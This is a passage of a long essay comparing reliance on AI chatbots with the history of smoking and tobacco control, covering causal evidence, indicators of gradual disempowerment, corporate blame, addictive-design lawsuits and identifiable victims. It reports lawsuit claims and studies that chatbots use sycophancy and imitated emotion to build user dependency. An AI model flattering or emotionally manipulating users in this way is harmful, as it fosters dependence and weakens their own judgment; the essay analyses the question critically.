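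Loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which concluded that lonely people turn to chatbots for company and may become lonelier as a result. A committee as cautious as the one in 1964 probably would not call companion chatbots a cause of unhappiness on this evidence. It would also be wrong to call them harmless, since the 1964 committee did not judge smoking to be a cause of bladder cancer, though smoking does cause it.

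### Why the doctors' study is hard to repeat

When Doll and Hill began their research, many smokers had been smoking for decades. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so even its earliest users have used it for about four years. If heavy reliance on AI caused a harm that took twenty years to appear, no study could have found it yet. That possibility is a reason to keep looking, but it is not evidence that such a harm exists.

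A long study of AI would also have to cope with a product that keeps changing. A doctor's report in the 1950s of smoking twenty cigarettes a day still made sense to researchers decades later. Contractor and Reyes gave their students GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, and Liu and colleagues used a newer model. Researchers who recorded only hours of "AI use" from 2026 to 2046 would be adding together very different things. They would do better to record which parts of a task people still do themselves, a measure that should still make sense when the software changes.

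Finding people to compare would also be hard. Most men smoked in 1950, but Doll and Hill could still compare heavy smokers with light ones, because a man's risk of lung cancer depended mainly on his own smoking. If AI harms people mainly through its effects on everyone around them, as in the product market trap, it harms users and non-users alike. Comparing the two groups would then show little difference, and might even make AI look beneficial, as it would with the Bakers and the Shahs.

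Hill's lecture describes a better method for this problem. In 1854 the physician John Snow studied a cholera outbreak in London by comparing houses supplied by different water companies. Houses with sewage-polluted water had 71 deaths per 10,000, while those with cleaner water had 5. Because Snow compared groups of households that shared a supply, he did not have to find individuals who had avoided the water around them. Researchers could compare whole schools, towns or government departments that adopt AI at different times. If a school district let its schools start using AI in a random order, the comparison would be stronger than Snow's.

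### Measuring lost influence

A test score cannot measure gradual disempowerment. Ruth might judge tenants as well as ever and still approve what the chatbot recommends, because her landlords will not pay for the time it takes to disagree. Conversely, a minister who could not draft a law may have a great deal of power over the people and machines that do.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking influence across a whole society, and suggest indicators for each part of it:

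- **Economy:** the share of national income that goes to workers, the share that goes to AI, how many major company decisions AI mainly makes, and how much money it spends without supervision.
- **Culture:** how much widely read or watched material AI creates, and how many people have close relationships with AI and how deep these go.
- **Politics:** how complex laws have become, how far courts, police and policymakers rely on AI, and how well democratic processes still influence what governments do.

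They admit it is hard to know what to measure these against. A doctor could tell that a patient had died without any theory about smoking, but no equivalent fact shows that someone has lost influence.

Most of these indicators also measure AI use rather than harm. The share of company decisions made by AI would show how much people relied on it, just as cigarettes per person showed how much Americans smoked. Cigarette consumption became alarming only when researchers could compare it with lung cancer deaths. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list as an open question how to tell when AI is extending people's abilities and when it is displacing their influence.

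Workers' share of income is the most practical indicator, because economists already measure it and it has been so steady in the United States that a large change would stand out. It could also reveal a loss that economic growth would hide, since national income can rise while workers get a smaller share of it. A large and lasting fall would support the gradual disempowerment argument but not prove it, because the share could fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and people might keep their influence by voting or by owning shares in the companies that use AI.

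The share of income that goes to AI would be harder to calculate. Ruth's office earns fees for work that she and a chatbot do together. If the subscription costs little, the accounts will show almost all of that income as Ruth's, even if the chatbot makes most of the decisions.

Company decisions pose a similar problem because, on paper, Ruth makes them all herself. An inspector could count how often she departs from the chatbot's advice, but she might agree with it more often simply because it has improved. A better test would be to slip in a few invented applicants, with recommendations that Ruth should reject by her own stated standards. If she accepts those recommendations, she is no longer really deciding. Firms could run this test regularly without putting any real tenant at risk.

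The complexity of laws seems the weakest indicator of damage. Tax codes confused people long before AI, and a chatbot that explains them well might leave citizens better able to challenge officials, even if the codes grew longer. The amount of material AI produces has a similar weakness, because a campaigner who uses AI to write leaflets may gain influence.

The effectiveness of democracy comes closest to measuring what people fear losing, which is their influence. Most of the other indicators measure something that might reduce that influence. Researchers could examine whether budgets and laws still change when voters change their minds, and whether this happens less often where government relies more on AI. Most countries hold elections only every few years, so the evidence would build up slowly, and rich lobbyists can also make governments ignore voters.

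Waiting for proof is also riskier with AI than it was with smoking. Some smokers died of lung cancer early enough for others to learn from their deaths while they could still quit. If people lost the power to change course, proof of that loss would come too late to be of much use. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want early warning signs, but they do not know at what level any of their indicators should cause alarm.

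Doll and Hill's study of doctors was persuasive partly because they recorded which doctors smoked before they knew which would die. Researchers could do the same now by recording how lettings agents, doctors and civil servants make decisions without AI, while many still do.

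## Who is responsible: a few companies or everyone

Doll and Hill showed that smoking causes lung cancer, but not that tobacco companies were to blame for it. A company that unknowingly sells a dangerous product has made a mistake, but it wrongs its customers if it knows of the danger and hides it. The case against the tobacco companies rests on evidence that they knew.

Blame for AI dependence seems harder to place than blame for smoking. If a tenant loses a flat because Ruth stopped checking the chatbot's recommendations, the company that built the chatbot played some part, but so did Ruth, the landlords who like her low fees, and the rival offices that made careful work hard to afford. Some people conclude that smoking, which they blame on a handful of companies, is a poor guide to a problem for which nearly everyone is to blame.

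### How the tobacco companies became culpable

In 1954 the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them to support science rather than shun it. By funding research, they could draw attention to scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease.

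The tobacco industry's plan could work without proving that cigarettes were safe, because a smoker who heard that experts disagreed had an excuse to put off quitting, and a politician had an excuse to put off a law. The industry paid researchers, developed studies and created its own journals, as Smith and McDaniel (2016) recount in *The Policy Dystopia Model*. Wendell Potter, a former health insurance executive whose account appears in *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, described tobacco as two industries, one that sells cigarettes and one that works full-time to create doubt.

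Outsiders could prove little of this until they saw the companies' own files. In 1994 a tobacco control researcher received a few thousand leaked documents. In 1998 Minnesota settled a lawsuit against the major companies on condition that they release millions of pages. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* reports that the Master Settlement Agreement, which the largest companies signed with 46 other states that year, required them to put documents on the internet. The collections hold an estimated 40 million pages, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of the cigarette maker Philip Morris, began with searches for terms such as "nicotine addiction" that returned more than 40,000 results.

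According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025), the files showed that the industry had known its products were addictive and caused cancer. A 1989 planning document for a major British tobacco company showed that firms knew their voluntary limits on marketing did not work. They promoted the limits anyway, to head off compulsory ones and gain access to governments. Their programmes to discourage young people from smoking were also meant to fight regulation, and researchers found that the programmes either had no effect or increased smoking.

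This deceit weakens the defence of smoking as a free choice. Mill would let a man cross an unsafe bridge once he knew the danger, but the tobacco companies hid what they knew about the danger of smoking and told the public that scientists disagreed.

The Master Settlement Agreement also cost the companies over $200 billion, but it did not ensure that states spent the money on reducing smoking. Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues (2014) found in *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* that higher payments per resident were associated with weaker tobacco control. The release of company documents may have been the more valuable part of the deal. Japan Tobacco did not sign and never had to open its files in this way, so outsiders know less about it. The companies that signed still withhold some documents as privileged or confidential, according to *Tobacco Company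 Efforts*.

Forty years passed between the founding of the tobacco industry's research committee and the leak of internal company documents. ChatGPT is four years old, so the lack of similar documents from AI companies is weak evidence about what they know.

### Few suppliers, many decisions

A few companies also supply most people's chatbots. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, and PPC Land reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Many people use both, so the figures overlap. These two companies decide how readily their chatbots flatter people, how much the chatbots sound like friends, and whether they give an answer or a hint. The companies also hold the usage data that would show which features make people dependent, as the Claims Journal commentary on addictive AI points out. Their control is incomplete,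 because other developers publish models that anyone can download and run.

But these companies do not make most of the decisions that the gradual disempowerment argument is about. An employer decides whether to replace its clerks, a school decides whether pupils may use a chatbot for homework, and a ministry decides whether an official must read each file. Ruth, not her supplier, decided to have the chatbot rank her tenants, and competition made it costly for her to go back to ranking them herself.

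Many groups shared responsibility for smoking too. Shops sold the cigarettes, employers let people smoke at their desks, governments collected the tax, and parents smoked in front of their children. People still blame the tobacco companies most, because those companies knew the most about the harm and lied about it. So AI suppliers are still responsible even if many others contribute to dependence on AI.

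A better reason to treat AI suppliers differently is that the effect of their product depends far more on how people use it. A cigarette harms the smoker's lungs whoever sold it. In the Turkish study, the ordinary chatbot set students back but the tutor version did not. A school that hands out the ordinary version shares the blame with the company that made it. So does a company that makes the ordinary version the default when it could easily offer the tutor.

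The Claims Journal commentary names governments, technology companies, researchers, civil society groups and users as the parties who could act. It argues that each currently assumes the problem is someone else's.

### Whether AI companies are copying the tobacco industry

In *We've been here before!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest argues that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public, as tobacco companies did. She notes that technology firms fund researchers and institutes, and that news coverage often leaves out these conflicts of interest. She also recalls the 1990s "sound science" campaign, in which Philip Morris spent ten years stirring up controversy over evidence that environmental toxins cause disease.

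Funding gives researchers a reason to favor the funder, so readers should know about it, but it does not show what the funder knows or conceals. AI companies also helped with two of the most worrying studies of AI dependence. Anthropic helped with the study of how users rated Claude, and OpenAI helped with the 28-day experiment with ChatGPT. Tobacco companies spent decades hiding findings of this kind. Nobody outside the AI companies knows what else they have found, but publishing these results makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know.

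Another version of the argument concerns lobbying. *Study: Big AI Uses Big Tobacco Tactics to Shape Regulation* (2026), a news report, describes research led by Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin. Birhane and colleagues compared 100 news articles about the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits with 27 established patterns of corporate capture, in which public institutions come to serve companies rather than the public. They found 249 matches. Among the most common were efforts to steer public debate, above all by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, and contested readings of existing law on subjects such as copyright and privacy. They also found political donations, retaliation against whistleblowers, and officials who left government for jobs at AI companies.

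These are real reasons to limit companies' influence over AI law, but they are weaker evidence of tobacco-style guilt. Journalists chose which events to report, so the count may reflect news coverage as much as lobbying. A company with a harmless product might also complain that regulation stifles innovation, and sometimes it would be right. The tobacco industry stood apart because it denied dangers it knew about, and a count of lobbying tactics cannot show whether AI companies have done the same. Zeerak Talat, the study's senior author, said the researchers could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

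ASH's *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026) avoids the argument about guilt by focusing on governments. ASH, a British charity that campaigns against smoking, was responding to Denmark's prime minister, who had said she would rather her children smoked than went on social media alone. The charity accepts that technology firms lobby as tobacco firms did, but thinks that ranking the harms oversimplifies two very different problems. It finds it more useful to compare how governments respond when evidence of harm threatens powerful commercial interests. Smoking fell because governments made the industry change, and ASH sees no reason to expect other industries to reform themselves.

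ASH was writing about social media, but its point would apply to AI companies even if chatbots never killed anyone. The point does assume that governments have evidence of harm to act on. That evidence was overwhelming for cigarettes by the time most governments acted, whereas the best experiments on AI have measured small effects over minutes or weeks. The history of tobacco is therefore a good reason for governments not to let AI companies judge the harm of their own products, but a weaker reason to assume that those products will be found harmful.

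### Tobacco exceptionalism

Public health researchers use the term "tobacco exceptionalism" for the idea that tobacco is uniquely dangerous and that its industry needs unique rules. The World Health Organization's treaty on tobacco control reflects this idea by requiring governments that join to protect their health policies from tobacco companies. The organisation sees "a fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health.

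McCambridge and Morris (2019), in *Comparing alcohol with tobacco*, accept that seeing tobacco as one of a kind was crucial to progress against smoking, but argue that it now keeps people from asking which lessons from tobacco apply to other products. Their example, alcohol, accounts for about 5% of deaths worldwide, against 8% for tobacco, and only a minority of drinkers are addicted. Yet in England alcohol costs the health service about £3.5 billion a year and wider society £21 billion, compared with £2.5 billion and £11 billion for tobacco. Higher prices and limits on sale are among the measures most likely to work for both products. But governments often treat alcohol companies as partners in making policy, which would be unthinkable for tobacco companies.

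The idea also gives other industries an excuse. In Australia, according to *Power and Other Commercial Determinants of Health*, politicians never seriously considered a tax on sugary drinks, partly because such products are "not as bad as tobacco". *Policy Actors’ Perceptions of Conflicts of Interest and Alcohol Industry Engagement* draws on interviews with people involved in British alcohol policy. Most of them did not want alcohol companies to face the same restrictions as tobacco companies, and one said that "Tobacco is bad for you, full stop", and that moderate drinking could be good for people.

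AI companies could make the same excuse with more justification, since their products do a great deal of good, but it would still be a bad reason to ignore particular harms. Alcohol may be a closer model for AI than tobacco is, because most drinkers are not addicted and the damage depends heavily on how people drink. *Alcohol marketing versus public health* observes that the alcohol industry seems invisible because pubs, restaurants and supermarkets sell its products. Similarly, a tenant who gets a letter from Ruth's office sees her letterhead, not the name of the company whose chatbot wrote it.

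Governments could shut cigarette makers out of health policy because they did not need the industry's help to work out how to reduce smoking. But regulators who shut out AI companies completely would know much less about how the models behave and how people use them. They could instead require the companies to hand over data without giving them a say in the rules.

### Lawsuits over addictive design

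American lawyers have already used the tobacco approach against social media companies. Their main obstacle was Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. To avoid it, they sued over the design of the apps, including endless feeds and videos that play automatically.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury accepted this argument in the case of a 20-year-old woman, Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). The judge refused a new trial in June. Meta appealed in July, and Google said it would too.

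Nobody has yet won a second verdict of this kind in Los Angeles. The next two young people due for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with every company (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026)). Another trial, over two teenagers' claims, began in late October but ended without a verdict after Meta and then Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled (Reuters's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)). Thousands of cases are still pending. A New Mexico jury also ordered Meta to pay $375 million for harm to children's mental health and safety, and Meta said it would appeal. The $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed in October concerned privacy and hate speech, not addiction.

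The biggest result is Meta's August 2026 settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Newspapers called it social media's "Big Tobacco" moment. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) sets out the terms, and *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) compares it with the tobacco agreement.

| | Tobacco companies, 1998 | Meta, 2026 |
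|---|---|---|
| Money | More than $200 billion | $12 billion, plus about $5 billion if rivals accept similar limits |
| Main limits | No advertising on billboards or public transport, and less sports sponsorship | For under-18s, two hours a day by default, no access from midnight to 6 a.m. and no notifications in school hours |
| Internal documents | Companies had to publish millions of pages | An independent auditor can see them, but the public probably will not see its reports |

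Shahid thinks Meta's limits are too weak, partly because teenagers or their parents must switch off autoplay or the personalised feed themselves, and most users keep the default settings. She quotes a former Meta engineer who compared the daily limit to letting someone smoke for only two hours a day. But Meta agreed to change the product itself, while the tobacco companies mainly changed how they advertised and went on selling the same cigarettes.

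The difference in documents may matter more in the long run. Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and that the settlement cut short a trial at which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would have testified. The states won money and rules sooner than a verdict might have brought them, but the public lost a chance to learn what the company knew.

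Lawyers are now using similar arguments against chatbot makers. Section 230 protects these companies less, because a chatbot's answers come from the company's own program, not other users. According to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), courts have already rejected the defence in chatbot cases. Character.AI has settled claims against it, and OpenAI alone faced more than 20 lawsuits by June. That month, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide. Eight more states sued on 14 October. Tech Justice Law (2026), a campaigning law group, filed one of the private cases, over the death of a 15-year-old.

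The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. They say it told the public its products were safe when they were harmful, and they cite, among other things, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify two claims in the complaints that are directly relevant to AI dependence. The states say that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to build dependency, and they list harm to critical thinking among the damage. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery give the dependency claim some support, but they do not show that OpenAI intended to build dependency. The states still have to prove all their claims, and whether they can may depend on internal documents.

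### A harm that no single product causes

Meta argued in the Los Angeles case that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". This did not persuade the jury, which only had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in Kaley's suffering. A court can therefore deal with harm that has several causes, as long as someone was injured and a company's design contributed to the injury.

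Some AI dependence would fit this pattern. Suppose Ruth's chatbot came with a button that approved all its recommendations at once, and the company's own tests had shown that people who used the button soon stopped reading the recommendations. A tenant wrongly refused a flat might then have a case against the company as well as against Ruth.

It is much harder to sue over the product market trap. Suppose two companies sell similar homework chatbots, and the Bakers sue the one whose chatbot their daughter uses. The company can truthfully say that its product helped her, because she would have done even worse without it while the Shahs' daughter had hers. If the Bakers reply that the company should have built a chatbot that gave only hints, it can say that pupils would have switched to its competitor. The competitor can say the same, and both companies are right, even though the chatbots leave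 both girls worse off.

Courts have found ways to deal with companies that can each blame the others. In 1980 the California Supreme Court heard the case of a woman who blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy. She could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court let her seek damages from several makers according to their market shares. Her mother had still taken one company's pills, whereas the Bakers' daughter loses points mainly because someone else uses a chatbot.

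States have another advantage as plaintiffs, because they can sue over costs that fall on a whole population. In the 1990s they sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers, and did not have to show which brand had harmed which patient. A state could try the same with AI if researchers could estimate the cost of, say, extra psychiatric care, but nobody can yet estimate the cost of lost influence.

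Under its settlement, Meta will cut its daily limit for teenagers from two hours to one if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat accept equivalent rules. The Bakers and the Shahs needed an agreement like this, and here the states can enforce it. A jury that finds one company negligent cannot bind its rivals this way.

Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, is alarmed that a company would pay state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors, and she knows of no precedent for it. TikTok has since made a similar offer to Alabama, which gets $116.2 million now and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller argues that states are using such deals to limit speech in ways the US Constitution would forbid them to do by law, and that the people affected, including teenagers, get no chance to object. An agreement among chatbot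 makers on what their products may say to adults would raise the same problem on a larger scale.

An agreement that bound every chatbot maker would still let employers replace their staff with AI and ministries automate their decisions. None of them need be negligent or dishonest, so a court would have nobody to find at fault. Only a government could set rules for all of them. Governments did eventually regulate smoking, although they earned a lot of tax from cigarettes. They would have a stronger reason to hold back on gradual disempowerment, because a state that can run on AI needs less from its citizens and has less reason to listen to them.

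## Whether a harm without identifiable victims can win attention

Governments acted against smoking partly because voters came to want them to. With AI dependence, voters may struggle to find anyone it has hurt. Ruth gets home an hour earlier, and the tenant who receives her courteous letter doesn't know that she used to think such cases through herself. If people respond mainly to victims they can picture, gradual disempowerment could progress far before many of them cared.

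### A named life and a statistical one

The economist Thomas Schelling drew the distinction in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. Once people hear of her, he wrote, "the post office will be swamped with nickels and dimes". He then imagined a report that without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals will decline and slightly more patients will die. He expected hardly anyone to cry over that report or send money.

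The girl is an identified victim and the patients are statistical ones. If worse hospitals cause one extra death per 100,000 patients, a state that treats a million people can expect ten more deaths, but nobody can identify those ten patients. Schelling proposed putting a value on small changes in risk instead of on particular lives. According to Banzhaf's *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life* (2014), Schelling hoped this would avoid the moral argument over pricing a life, but it made the argument worse. Economists now routinely use the method to judge safety measures.

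Schelling's girl also differs from the patients in that readers know her age and predicament. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, removed these differences. They asked people to help the charity Habitat for Humanity build a house for a needy family, and told them either that the charity had already selected the family or that it would do so later. Neither group learned anything about the family, yet people gave more when the charity had already selected it.

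A better-known experiment used a fuller description of a victim. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people on an American campus $5 each for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. People whose letter gave statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans donated $1.17 on average. Those whose letter showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old in Mali facing severe hunger, donated an average of $2.83.

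Half the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people tend to react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Among them, the average gift to Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics stayed low at $1.26. In another experiment, with 159 people, participants gave an average of $2.38 when they read only Rokia's story and $1.43 when they also saw the statistics. Thinking about numbers seemed to weaken sympathy for one child without creating any for the millions described in the statistics.

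Later research gives good reason to doubt these results. Maier, Wong and Feldman tried to replicate the 2006 finding and found no effect of identifying the victim. FORRT's online atlas of replications records this as a failure in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. In *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which explains about a quarter of one per cent of the differences in how much people help. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments, found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and estimated the correlation at 0.002.

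Lee and Feeley thought the identifiable victim effect held up mainly in narrow circumstances, such as when people see a photograph of a single poor child who bears little blame for needing help. In the studies reported in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identified victims stirred people's feelings but did not reliably raise donations.

Identifiable victims could still affect public attention. In 1987 Americans gave more than $700,000 to "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen down a well in Texas. But she is famous because her story caught on, and nobody keeps a list of the children whose stories did not. The experiments have a different weakness, because they test what a stranger does with $5 after reading one letter, which is very different from months of news about one person. They give little support to the idea that a harm must have a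 named victim before anyone will act on it.

### How smoking's dead got faces

At first, smoking's victims could also be identified only statistically. Non-smokers get lung cancer too, so a doctor could not prove that cigarettes had caused a particular smoker's cancer, let alone which cigarettes. Doctors could still estimate the odds. In Doll and Hill's study of doctors, the heaviest smokers died of lung cancer at 32 times the rate of non-smokers. If smoking caused the difference, it caused 31 of every 32 of their lung cancer deaths, or 97%. Among those smoking fewer than 15 cigarettes a day, the share was still 88%.

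Anyone who blamed cigarettes for a heavy smoker's lung cancer would therefore almost always have been right. Individual cases are harder to attribute when the increase in risk is smaller. Smokers died of coronary thrombosis at up to twice the rate of non-smokers, so at most half of their deaths from it were due to smoking, and a campaigner who blamed cigarettes for one such death might easily have been wrong.

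Campaigners made good use of their near-certainty about lung cancer. The actor Yul Brynner recorded a warning against smoking before he died of lung cancer in 1985, and the American Cancer Society broadcast it the next year. From 2012 the CDC ran advertisements in which Terrie Hall, who had lost her voice box to throat cancer, put in her false teeth and covered the hole in her neck with a scarf.

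But smoking had started to fall long before these advertisements, after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, which was a review of statistics. Statistics can evidently move people who might be victims themselves, as every smoker who heard about the report might have been.

### People who had not chosen to smoke

However sad a smoker's death was, the tobacco industry could reply that the smoker had chosen to smoke. Mercy For Animals, a charity that studied the anti-smoking movement for lessons it could use itself, describes how campaigners countered this argument by talking about young people and victims of second-hand smoke, who had not really made a choice.

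Non-smokers' rights became a political issue before there was much evidence that second-hand smoke was harmful. In 1975 a lawyer for an American anti-smoking group spoke on the subject at an international conference in New York, as Bunk's *Nonsmokers, Unite!* recounts. Three years later the polling firm Roper warned the tobacco industry that the issue was "no longer what the smoker does to himself, but what he does to others". According to *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, Roper considered this the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced and advised the industry to make research on non-smokers' health its top priority.

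The evidence came in 1981, when Hirayama published *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer*. For 14 years, Hirayama had followed 91,540 married Japanese women who did not smoke, using death certificates to identify those who died. Interviewers had asked husbands and wives separately about their habits.

| Husband's smoking | Wives who died of lung cancer | Deaths per 100,000 wives a year | Rate compared with the first row |
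|---|---|---|---|
| None, or occasional | 32 | 8.7 | 1 |
| Former smoker, or 1–19 cigarettes a day | 86 | 14.0 | 1.61 times |
| 20 or more a day | 56 | 18.1 | 2.08 times |

If the wives of smokers had died at the rate in the first row, about 62 of the 174 deaths would not have occurred. Husbands' drinking made no clear difference, which suggests that the smoke caused the extra deaths, rather than something else about homes with unhealthy husbands.

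Most later studies found a smaller effect. By 1986 they suggested an added risk of 20% to 50%, according to *Passive smoking*, a review published that year. The review warned that some of this might not be real, because smokers tend to marry smokers and some wives who said they had never smoked probably had. The studies could also understate the risk, since everyone breathes some tobacco smoke, including the wives of nonsmokers. More recent American research, collected in *Second-Hand Smoke Exposure and Risk of Lung Cancer Among Nonsmokers*, still includes a finding of doubled risk for women whose husbands smoked more than forty cigarettes a day.

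The tobacco industry attacked Hirayama with advertisements that reached an estimated 80% of Americans. Ong and Glantz report in *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time* that the industry's own scientists had privately concluded he was right. The dispute drew in other researchers who wanted to know which side was correct. By 1986 there were 13 studies, and the Surgeon General concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer.

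This meant that, by Mill's principle, supporters of a smoking ban no longer had to show that smokers misjudged their own good. *Evidence and argument in policymaking*, a study of American debates on workplace smoking, quotes one legislator who spoke of "a right of the public to be protected from that smoke". Opponents talked about "big brother" and control. *Participation and argument in legislative debate on statewide smoking restrictions* covers similar debates, in which opponents argued that businesses should make their own decisions.

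Bayer and Colgrove (2002), in *Science, politics, and ideology in the campaign against environmental tobacco smoke*, think American campaigners had little choice but to emphasize harm to bystanders, because the public disliked open paternalism. The campaigners did worry about bystanders, but they also hoped that restrictions would reduce smoking by making it less acceptable. In the 1970s they pressed for bans on incomplete evidence. They turned out to be right about the harm, but a campaign run this way could just as easily have been wrong.

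People who worked in smoke made the strongest witnesses, since they could not avoid it without losing their wages. Flight attendants campaigned for smoke-free cabins, and national reports on second-hand smoke helped bring about a smoking ban on American flights, according to *How society treats smoking*. In 1991 Norma Broin, a flight attendant with lung cancer who had never smoked, led a lawsuit for cabin crew, which the tobacco companies settled in 1997 by paying $300 million for a research foundation. Heather Crowe, an Ottawa waitress who had also never smoked, developed lung cancer after forty years in smoky restaurants and appeared in the Canadian government's television advertisements.

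Nobody could prove that second-hand smoke had caused either woman's cancer. If it raises the risk of lung cancer by 20% to 50%, it accounts for only a sixth to a third of lung cancers among exposed non-smokers, though the share may be higher for people who spent their working lives in it. The harm to smokers was far larger and more certain, but the harm to bystanders did more to justify smoking bans because bystanders had not agreed to the risk.

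### Who could play these parts for AI

A student who cannot work unaided is the nearest equivalent of the young smoker. Mill excluded children from his defence of free choice, and a fourteen-year-old whose school hands out a chatbot has chosen even less than one who buys cigarettes. But it would be hard to show that a chatbot had harmed a particular student. In the Turkish experiment, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on average than those who had practised without it. A student who got 50 might have got 60 without the chatbot, or might have got 50 anyway.

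The Bakers' daughter would be more like a bystander if she refused AI and lost the scholarship to a girl who used it. Her case would persuade people only if AI makes pupils learn less. Otherwise she is like the farmer who kept his horses, and the sensible advice is to let her use it.

Workers who lose a skill are unlikely to win much sympathy, since many of them chose the tool, still have their jobs and notice nothing. Ruth would be baffled to be presented as a victim. The people these workers serve are more likely to win sympathy. If the colonoscopy study is right, some patients went home with growths that their doctors would once have found. These patients did not choose the tool, and doctors can count the harm.

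Doctors missed growths before they had AI, so a patient who later developed cancer could not show that the reason was skill the doctor had lost by relying on it. The tool may also be helping patients whose doctors use it, and a campaign based only on one patient's story would leave that out.

The victim who best fits the gradual disempowerment argument would be a citizen whose case no official understands. Britain has had similar cases without AI. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, after the Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, showed shortfalls that did not exist. Officials trusted the software, and staff told many of the accused that nobody else had the problem. The victims were identifiable, and the magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009. Yet the government moved to clear everyone only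 in January 2024, days after a television drama had brought the scandal to millions of viewers.

Winning attention took fifteen years, a court victory and a well-written drama, even though people had gone to prison. A citizen who merely gets a worse decision would find it harder to get noticed. The waitress could see the smoke and who was making it, but Ruth's tenant sees an ordinary letter and may never learn that a chatbot chose the terms.

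It is also unclear who would take the victims' side. According to Mercy For Animals, only about 45% of American adults smoked even when smoking was at its peak, so non-smokers were a majority with a grievance. But most American adults already use chatbots, so a movement made up only of non-users would start small and probably shrink. Chatbot users could join too. A tenant who uses a chatbot for recipes has not agreed to let Ruth's chatbot decide where she lives, and she can object to that without giving up her own.

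### What the lawsuits draw attention to

The people named in lawsuits against chatbot makers mostly suffered sudden, terrible harms, such as a teenager's suicide. Their families have drawn more attention to chatbots' dangers than exam scores could. Some of that attention may spread to slower harms, because the design features these cases blame, such as flattery and imitation of human emotion, also affect people who are in no danger. The eight states suing OpenAI also list harm to critical thinking in their complaints.

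A shocking case could also distract people from the wider harm. Terrie Hall's throat cancer was one of the illnesses that the statistics counted, so anyone moved by her was moved by the harm itself. A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot is not an example of people losing influence over their institutions. Someone shocked by it will naturally ask for crisis helplines, age checks and a chatbot that detects signs of despair. A company could provide all of these and truthfully say that its product was safer, while Ruth's chatbot went on choosing tenants. Adults might also conclude that dependence on AI is a problem only for troubled teenagers.

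These cases will probably draw the most attention to attachment to AI companions, because researchers already worry about milder forms of the relationships the victims had with chatbots. They will probably draw the least attention to reliance on AI by courts, employers and ministries. The people harmed by that reliance are tenants, patients and claimants, and hardly any of them have yet had reason to ask a lawyer whether AI was involved.

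## How tobacco control overcame smokers' attachment

The flight attendants and the Ottawa waitress gave governments a reason to act, but many smokers enjoyed smoking, and governments still had to get them to smoke less. Tobacco control is the name for the laws, taxes, campaigns, treatments and lawsuits governments used. Most of these measures made smoking more expensive, less convenient or more frightening, and hardly any tried to talk smokers out of liking cigarettes. Some reached teenagers before they had formed a habit.

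Governments usually brought in several measures at once, which makes it hard to say how much each one did. *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model* estimates their joint effect by simulating the American population with and without the policies adopted after 1993. In the simulation, the share of men who smoked cigarettes and used no smokeless tobacco would have been 35% higher in 2017 without the policies, which means they cut that share by about a quarter. There were also about 436,000 fewer deaths by 2017 in the simulation with the policies. A model like this assumes an effect for each policy, so its estimates can be no more reliable than the studies of single measures they are based on.

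### Health news

In 1958, only 44% of Americans told Gallup pollsters that smoking caused lung cancer. By 1968, four years after the Surgeon General's report, 78% did. Few smokers quit right after the report. The number of cigarettes smoked per American fell by about 3.5% in 1964, then rose slightly over the next two years.

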